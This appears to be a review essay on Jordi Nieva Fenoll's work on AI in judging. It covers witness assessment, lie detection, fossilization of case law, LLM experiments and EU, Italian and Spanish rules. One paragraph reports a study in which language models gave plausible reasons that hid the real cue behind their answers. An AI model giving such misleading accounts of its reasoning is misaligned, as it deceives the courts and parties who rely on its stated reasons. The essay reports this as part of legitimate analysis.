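Nieva Fenoll's central distinction in these chapters is between a person's risk of offending and proof that the person committed a particular crime. An alcoholic may be more prone to violence, he writes, but it is "very different" to say that the person committed a particular homicide. The trial has to establish the homicide, and the tendency may at most help a judge assess later whether the person might reoffend. The distinction matters, he later explains, because judges who are nearly convinced of someone's guilt sometimes use the defendant's profile to remove their remaining doubt.

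An invented example shows the size of the mistake. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, 5,000 of them alcoholics, and an alcoholic is five times as likely as anyone else to commit a homicide. If one of these adults kills someone and there is no other evidence, the chance that a given alcoholic did it is 1 in 24,000, compared with 1 in 120,000 for any other adult. Alcoholism therefore proves almost nothing, even though it makes guilt five times as likely.

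The arithmetic is less reassuring when there are few suspects. If only two people could be the killer and one is an alcoholic, the same ratio gives an 83% chance that the alcoholic did it. A court that accepted this reasoning would blame the alcoholic in every such case, including those where he was innocent. So the distinction cannot rest on statistics alone, and also needs the principle that courts convict people for what they did, whatever group they belong to. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied part of that principle to forecasts by banning systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime.

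### Witnesses

Chapter IV turns from predicting what people may do to weighing evidence of what they have done. Automating this would be easy if the law fixed the value of each kind of evidence, as it once did with rules on how many witnesses made a full proof. Modern judges weigh evidence freely, so Nieva Fenoll looks for parts of that work with some objective basis.

In weighing evidence, a machine's advice is best suited to assessing the conditions in which a witness saw something. Memory is fallible, and distance, poor light, stress and alcohol make it worse. ADVOKATE, a program from the early 2000s, assesses eyewitnesses on such conditions. It takes its name from a British police checklist that includes the length of the observation, the distance, the visibility, any obstruction and the time since the event. Nieva Fenoll accepts this kind of help as long as statistics do not replace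 the facts of the case. A witness who was forty metres away at night may still be right, particularly if she saw someone she knows well, such as her brother.

He then considers what the witness says. A statement gains value if it is coherent, set in a believable context and corroborated by other evidence. It loses value if it contains opportunistic remarks, which help one side without answering the question. He thinks an algorithm could include these factors, though not easily. Nieva-Fenoll has since lost faith in coherence, warning in 2025 that a statement may be coherent because it was rehearsed. He has kept the most confidence in corroboration. If there is neither corroboration nor an objective reason to doubt the witness, such as darkness, he now wants judges to admit that they can't tell whether the witness lied.

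In 2022, Nieva-Fenoll proposed a similarly modest design, a list of alerts instead of an automatic assessor. The program prompts the judge to assess light, distance, stress, possible motives to lie and the other points. It can then help draft the reasons, but it gives no credibility score. The design deliberately avoids the problems of COMPAS, and it leaves the judge no number to anchor on. But a judge who already believes the witness can still fill in every box accordingly. A second tool might help by proposing several explanations of the evidence, so that the judge does not merely try to confirm the first. Nieva-Fenoll fears, however, that this tool would take its explanations, and their errors, from old cases.

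Nieva Fenoll is most confident about using AI to screen questions, where he expects it to be "very efficient". The aim is neutral wording, and there is good evidence that wording affects answers. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students whose question said the cars "smashed" into each other estimated about 41 miles an hour on average, while those whose question said "contacted" estimated about 32. Current language models are well suited to spotting such words and suggesting neutral ones, so this task looks easier to achieve than it did in 2018. A judge would still have to decide when a lawyer may press a hostile witness.

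Nieva Fenoll was also fairly hopeful about neuroscience. One method measures the P300, an electrical response in the brain that occurs roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something significant. If a suspect's brain reacts to a picture of the murder weapon but not to other knives, the suspect probably recognises it, but a bystander who saw the crime would recognise it too. Another method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks changes in blood flow in the brain while someone answers questions. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported in 2011 that fMRI identified every liar in their experiment until the participants learned to make tiny movements of their fingers and toes, after which accuracy fell to 33%. Neither method can easily expose a false memory, because the witness believes it. By 2022, Nieva Fenoll described truthfulness as a frontier that science had yet to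 reach.

Judges who watch a witness's face do no better. Nieva-Fenoll cites a 2020 statement in which 51 experts rejected the use of non-verbal behaviour to detect lies. Software that reads only the words avoids this error, but its record is also poor. Spain's national police used Veripol to identify false robbery reports from their text. Pérez Chávez reports that it was 90% accurate in early tests on closed cases and 96% accurate later. These figures depend on whether the police had correctly identified the false reports in those cases. The police stopped using Veripol in 2024.

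General language models have not solved the problem of detecting lies either. In one set of tests on interrogations, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) found that a model recognised 86% of lies but only 20% of truthful statements, because it classified most statements as lies. Newer models may do better, but courts seldom learn for certain which witnesses lied, so there is little reliable data for training or testing them.

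### Documents and experts

Nieva Fenoll distinguishes knowing what a document literally says from understanding what it means. For the meaning, he writes, "the human being is necessary", though AI can help. This is the most dated judgment in chapter IV. A language model can now explain an ambiguous clause, compare it with the rest of the contract and read two years of emails to see how the parties understood it. But it can't take into account information that never reached the file. "I'll take care of your brother" may be a promise or a threat, and which one it is may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded. A judge who reads only the file has the same problem, but can question the people involved.

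Evidence has meanwhile become harder to authenticate. In *¿Tiene aún sentido el proceso penal?*, Nieva-Fenoll (2025) counts deepfakes, convincing fabricated images or recordings, among the growing difficulties of proof in criminal cases. A program may interpret a voice message perfectly but still be no help if the voice is fake.

Expert evidence requires judges to assess people whose expertise they lack, which Nieva-Fenoll later called a contradiction in terms. The book first considers using software to score the expert's CV. Software can count degrees, publications and years of practice, but Onfray Vivanco notes that a proper assessment goes beyond such data. A professor with two hundred articles on bridges may know little about tunnels, and a scoring system would encourage experts to collect whatever it counts.

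"Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial" then turns to the criteria from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court told judges how to assess scientific evidence. They should ask whether others can test the method, whether it has passed peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. A program can search for publications, standards and reported error rates, and survey the literature for signs of acceptance, though a widely accepted method may still be unreliable, as forensic bite-mark comparison showed. Deciding whether a laboratory error rate applies to a smudged fingerprint on a door handle requires scientific judgment.

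Nieva Fenoll sees more promise in checking the report itself for wrong calculations, disproportionate measurements and conclusions that do not follow from the expert's own data, all of which judges find very hard to notice. Suppose an engineer calculates a car's speed from a 20-metre skid to a standstill, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.7. The standard formula gives about 60 km/h, so a program would immediately catch a figure of 80. If the road was wet and the right coefficient was 0.4, the speed was only about 45 km/h. A current language model could also flag the assumed coefficient, and the judge could then ask the engineer about it.

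## Writing the judgment and the rights that limit the machine

In chapter V, Nieva Fenoll objects to letting a machine decide a case and explain the decision once the court has weighed the evidence. In a passage that Onfray Vivanco quotes, he warns that the machine would decide by "crushing statistical variables" and so always in the same way. Its decisions would then be added to its data and strengthen its prejudices, so he concludes that AI "tends to fossilize decisions".

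### How the law could fossilize

Suppose 60 of a country's 100 rulings on an unclear repair clause favour landlords, and a program decides each new case the way the majority was decided. After another 100 cases, landlords have won 160 of 200, so their share has risen from 60% to 80% without anyone offering a new argument. A program that copied the proportions would keep the share at 60%, but it would have to give different answers to tenants in identical positions.

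Human courts have a milder version of this problem. In 2022 Nieva-Fenoll wrote that case law also fossilizes under a system of precedent, and that copying and pasting has already had the same effect. But a judge can break with the past, whereas Nieva-Fenoll thinks a machine can't change until the people who control its algorithm intervene. Often they can only build a new tool, which will have the same weakness.

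Experiments with language models support part of this claim. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant but not by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment, and changing its instructions did not make it decide like the judges.

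Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car-accident case in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. But some versions of the case gave the court a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate discretion.

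These models follow legal authority more closely than judges do. But GPT-4o changed its decisions when the researchers changed the precedent, which a fossilized system would not do. A machine may therefore readily apply changes in the law, and the greater danger is that nobody will be left to make them.

Language models also don't always decide in the same way. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly put 500 questions from real cases to three models, with settings meant to keep the answers constant. Depending on the model, the answer changed sides on about 11% to 50% of the questions. Newer models may be steadier. This variation doesn't help the law develop, because it doesn't come from new arguments.

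None of these experiments tested what happens when a system learns from its own judgments. The nearest evidence is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each version of a small language model on text generated by the previous one. Quality fell and rare content tended to disappear first, but the decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text. In a court's records, the rare content would include unusual cases and dissenting opinions. Nieva Fenoll's warning is therefore sound for a system that learns mostly from its own judgments, and the remedy is for people to keep writing some of them.

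### Help with proof, argument and reasons

A standard of proof sets how strongly the evidence must support a fact before a court may accept it. Nieva Fenoll doubts that anyone can make these standards fully objective. He writes that people can be sure that 2 + 2 is 4 or that gravitational waves exist, but usually not that a witness has lied. He expects AI to give judges "formidable" assistance in weighing evidence, but they would supervise and complete its work, much as they now choose among the cases a search engine finds.

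The tool Nieva-Fenoll proposed in 2022, which lists several explanations of the evidence, could help here. In the version of the standards he prefers, a conclusion becomes safer as the evidence rules out the alternatives. If a warehouse burns down, a program might list arson by the owner, faulty wiring and a break-in as possible causes. The judge would then know before the trial that an electrician's report matters, because it could rule out faulty wiring. The judge would still have to decide whether any remaining doubt is reasonable.

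Bonet Navarro (2023), a professor of procedural law in Valencia, thinks machines could one day replace judges in many cases. In *El juicio y el prejuicio por la máquina*, he instead proposes a system that would score the reliability of each piece of evidence, add and subtract the scores, and accept a fact if the total exceeds a fixed percentage. He argues that this would only replace one approximation with another, because a judge's conviction is also approximate.

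But simple addition would count two witnesses separately even if one was only repeating what the other had told him. A fixed percentage would also make the accepted error explicit. If the scores were accurate and the threshold were 95%, one in twenty defendants convicted with a score of exactly 95% would be innocent. Courts already risk convicting innocent people, but no parliament has to vote on how large that risk may be.

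For legal argument, Nieva Fenoll reviews programs that suggest arguments or case law:

| Tool | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| CATO | Compared a trade-secrets dispute with earlier ones, to teach students to argue from cases | University system of the 1990s |
| ArguMed | Let users diagram arguments and showed which claims survived the objections | Research prototype |
| QuestMap | Linked questions, possible answers and the arguments for and against them | Discontinued |
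| ROSS Intelligence | Answered legal research questions put in ordinary language | Closed in 2021, during a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters |
| Jurimetría | Analyses Spanish judgments, including success rates and how long cases take | Still on sale |

Nieva Fenoll thought AI could hardly go beyond such suggestions outside simple procedures, because legal argument is an exercise in persuasion. That view is now out of date, because language models write fluent and often persuasive arguments on almost any legal question. But fluent text can still be wrong. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that members of their staff had used AI to draft and that contained serious errors.

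Nieva Fenoll also expects the statement of reasons, the part of a judgment that explains the decision, to become shorter. As judges come to trust the tools, they will explain only what did not depend on the machine, just as nobody justifies a spell-checker's correction. He regrets this to some extent, because he considers the statement of reasons extremely useful for the defence and for preventing arbitrary decisions. But he adds that many judges have in practice already abandoned it by copying and pasting.

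A losing party most needs reasons on the points the machine decided, but asking the program to write them is only a partial solution. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then often chose "A" when it was wrong and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Nieva-Fenoll criticises judges who do something similar by settling on a result by intuition and then fitting the reasons to it. In both cases, an appeal court can check whether the stated reasons justify the result, even if it can't learn what produced it.

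### Independence and impartiality

Chapter V ends with judicial independence, which chapter VI takes up as part of a wider argument about human rights. Nobody can threaten a machine or offer it promotion, but Nieva Fenoll writes that its programmer's ideology can decisively influence the algorithm. The protection judges now have therefore has to cover programmers as well.

Nieva Fenoll is not alarmed that something outside the judge would shape the decision, because written statutes have always done so. Onfray Vivanco objects that an algorithm, unlike a statute, is not law. A parliament debates a statute in public, voters can remove the people who passed it, and in many countries a constitutional court can annul it. A programmer who chooses between two readings of an unclear statute settles the question for everyone without any of these controls. Parliament could partly answer the objection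 by enacting the tool's main rules. That would work for a child support formula, but no parliament can usefully debate the billions of numerical settings in a language model.

Nieva Fenoll takes impartiality to mean the absence of emotions such as affection and hatred. A machine has no emotions, so he applies the requirement to its design and asks for algorithms that are "egalitarian in general, and not discriminatory". The dispute over COMPAS showed that this demand is incomplete, because someone still has to choose which measure of equality to use. He also wants to leave room for humanity when a judge applies a general rule to a particular person, and he doubts that algorithms can follow changes in social attitudes fully and in real time.

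In a 2022 article in English, Nieva-Fenoll imagines a system that continuously tracks what the population feels. It could apply the law accordingly and might even make statutes unnecessary, leaving judges to check the algorithm. He then hesitates, because public opinion is fickle and people may consider some stability fair. A stronger objection is that courts often protect people whom the majority dislikes, and a judge who constantly measured public feeling would help them least.

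### Defence, appeals and innocence

The right of defence requires that the parties know the algorithm, because otherwise they can't challenge what it does. Nieva Fenoll traces the demand that it be made public to the *Loomis* case. Publication is enough when the tool is a short formula, but a defence lawyer would learn almost nothing from the settings of a language model. The lawyer would learn more from the tool's instructions, training data and error rates, and from running the case again with one fact changed. If changing the defendant's address changes the result, the defence has a concrete ground of appeal.

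Nieva Fenoll expects fewer appeals. With software upholding the precedents, the high courts would rule only to change them, and he thinks their judgments would then "shine" as never before. This is his best answer to his own worry about fossilization, because it leaves changing the law to people. In the later English article, however, AI would make supreme courts disappear because they would have nothing to add to a law whose aims and history were fully recorded. Parliament would then have to make every change to the law, and it rarely has time for the problems of a single unusual case.

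In the book, Nieva-Fenoll also foresees an AI defence before an AI judge, and warns that lawyers who do only routine work with AI tools may become dispensable. In his 2022 version, one application argues for the client, while the judging application weighs the evidence and has to discover the bias. Eloquence would no longer help, but a rich client could still gain an advantage by hiring a better expert on the algorithm.

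He goes further for criminal trials, imagining a single application that investigates and judges without a prosecutor, since a machine has no emotions to make it partial. That conclusion does not follow, because courts separate the two roles partly to guard against an investigator's attachment to a theory of the crime, and he himself thinks a machine's confirmation bias can be even more extreme than a person's.

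Chapter VI ends with privacy and the presumption of innocence. Nieva Fenoll warns against collecting data indiscriminately, and applies his distinction between a tendency and an act to the investigation as well as the verdict. Police who start from a profile will look for evidence mainly against people who fit it, so the harm may be done long before a judge sees the file.

### Two opposing views of the robot judge

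Bonet Navarro (2022), in *La giurisdizione in un futuro non necessariamente distopico*, thinks most objections to replacing the judge concern current technology or statutes, both of which can change. He considers judging a technical activity with nothing magical about it. A system could accept the facts the parties agree on, apply the burden of proof where nobody offers evidence, and score the evidence where it conflicts. He expects its judgments to be imperfect, as human ones are, but comparable in quality and much faster.

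Nieva Fenoll would also rebuild the guarantees of independence. The people who create and maintain the algorithm would be chosen through objective selection, have temporary security of tenure and be barred from conflicting jobs. Technical experts would join the judicial council. A human high court would still set and change precedents, and people would hear at least the appeals against criminal convictions.

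Bonet Navarro accepts much of the case against statistical judging. He distinguishes judgment from "prejudice", by which he means a forecast of how a lawsuit will end. For a claim at first instance he offers this formula:

risk of failure (%) = (1 − *A* × *D* × *N* × *O*) × 100

Here *A* and *D* are the prospects that the claimant and the defendant can establish their facts, *N* is the existence of legal rules that support the claim, and *O* covers other circumstances. With a score of 0.9 for each, the risk is about 34%. As written, the formula lowers the claimant's risk when the defence is stronger, so it makes sense only if the user scores *D* in reverse. Nieva Fenoll considers such forecasts useful for deciding whether to sue or settle, but much too uncertain for a judgment. He agrees that comparing a case with similar past ones and copying the result is not an acceptable way to judge.

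That concession removes the crudest form of fossilization, and his high court deals with part of the rest. The best reply is that high courts usually change the law only after lower courts have disagreed with one another or a judge has tried a new argument. If a single system decided every lower-court case, the high court would see few such signs that a precedent had stopped working.

In *Problemas legales del juez robot desde una perspectiva procesal y orgánica*, Gómez Colomer, a professor of procedural law in Castellón, rejects the robot judge altogether for now. He argues that it would violate the principle of a democratic state under the rule of law, judicial independence, impartiality and the right to a judge designated in advance by law. Spain's constitution entrusts justice to judges, and everyone has always understood that to mean human beings. The people take no part, even indirectly,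 in making the algorithm, so a machine that judged with it would lack democratic legitimacy.

Nieva Fenoll also attacks what he calls the fallacy of small cases, in which supporters start by using the machine for a €100 debt and, if it works, say it would be irresponsible not to extend it to harder cases. Keeping a judge in charge doesn't reassure him either, because a judge who ignored the machine's answer would have had no reason to consult it. Police officers almost always left VioGén's ratings unchanged, which suggests that his fear of judges deferring to the machine is realistic.

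Nieva Fenoll's constitutional argument is strong as a description of current law but weaker as a reason never to change it, and he accepts that an amendment could allow machine judges. A statute listing the automated procedures could also slow the expansion he fears. He himself raises the hardest question for his position, whether it is better to wait ten years for a human judgment or get one from a machine in minutes. He answers that the constitutional sacrifice is too great and that reformers should look for other ways to reduce the backlog, but he does not say which.

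### Nieva Fenoll's later limit

In 2022, Nieva-Fenoll set an ethical limit that falls between these two positions, allowing automated judging only in truly repetitive cases. His reason is that the executive will usually pay for the technology, so total automation would replace the judges' will with the government's, and the "justice of judges" would become the justice of programmers and whoever influences them. He also points out that a machine would treat some cases as identical even though the parties' social and economic circumstances are very different.

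By 2023 Nieva Fenoll was more worried about private companies than about governments. He imagines a firm that controls the software for eviction cases and wants to buy housing cheaply. The firm could slow the procedure down, without falsifying any judgments, until small landlords gave up and sold. Once it owned enough homes, it could speed evictions up again. A company could also bankrupt smaller competitors by slowing debt claims.

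He therefore wants states to build the tools themselves. They would recruit technical staff with the same guarantees of independence as judges, decide what the tools are for, and have parliament approve those aims by a large majority. Judges would fill in questionnaires on why they believed a witness or preferred one reading of a statute, because published judgments do not fully explain this. The engineers would build the application only after these steps, and the state would then disclose its algorithms. He rejects loading every past judgment into a system like ChatGPT, because the system would inherit old errors and stop case law from evolving.

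The questionnaires are the weakest part of the plan. Nieva Fenoll himself says that judges often can't explain why one result seems fairer to them, so many of their answers would be rationalisations. Public ownership would remove the excuse of trade secrets but not the danger he had described a year earlier, because a government can also want evictions to be slow.

Nieva Fenoll takes the same position in his recent book, *Hacia el proceso judicial del siglo XXII* ("Towards the judicial process of the 22nd century"). According to Canosa Suárez (2026), in *Hacia el proceso judicial del siglo XXII, de Jordi Nieva Fenoll*, he sees automated judging as still limited but inevitable in repetitive or low-value matters, and generative AI as a necessary support for drafting and legal analysis. He also warns of a judicial dystopia of opaque, privatised or politically manipulated systems. Among other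 proposals, he would abolish the burden of proof, a rule that Bonet Navarro's machine would need whenever the parties offered no evidence.

### The rules on AI in judging

European lawmakers have so far favoured letting AI assist judges rather than replace them. The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any system that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. It leaves out purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments. Suppliers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and the people overseeing the systems must be able to disregard their output. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Recital 61 states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", though a recital guides interpretation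 and is not binding by itself.

Italy has made the same principle binding. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. It makes no exception for repetitive cases, so it is stricter than Nieva Fenoll's position. But it lets the Ministry of Justice regulate AI in the organisation of the courts and, until the AI Act fully applies, authorise trials of AI systems, which gives the executive much of the influence he fears.

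Spain's Instruction 2/2026 sets almost the same limit as the Italian law, but it was issued by the judges' own governing council. It requires judges to review every AI draft in full. This addresses Gómez Colomer's worry about automatic approval only formally, because it is hard to tell a careful review from a quick one.

None of the three texts gives the parties the full access to the algorithm that Nieva Fenoll demands. Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest. It entitles people significantly affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk system to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it gives them no right to test the system themselves.
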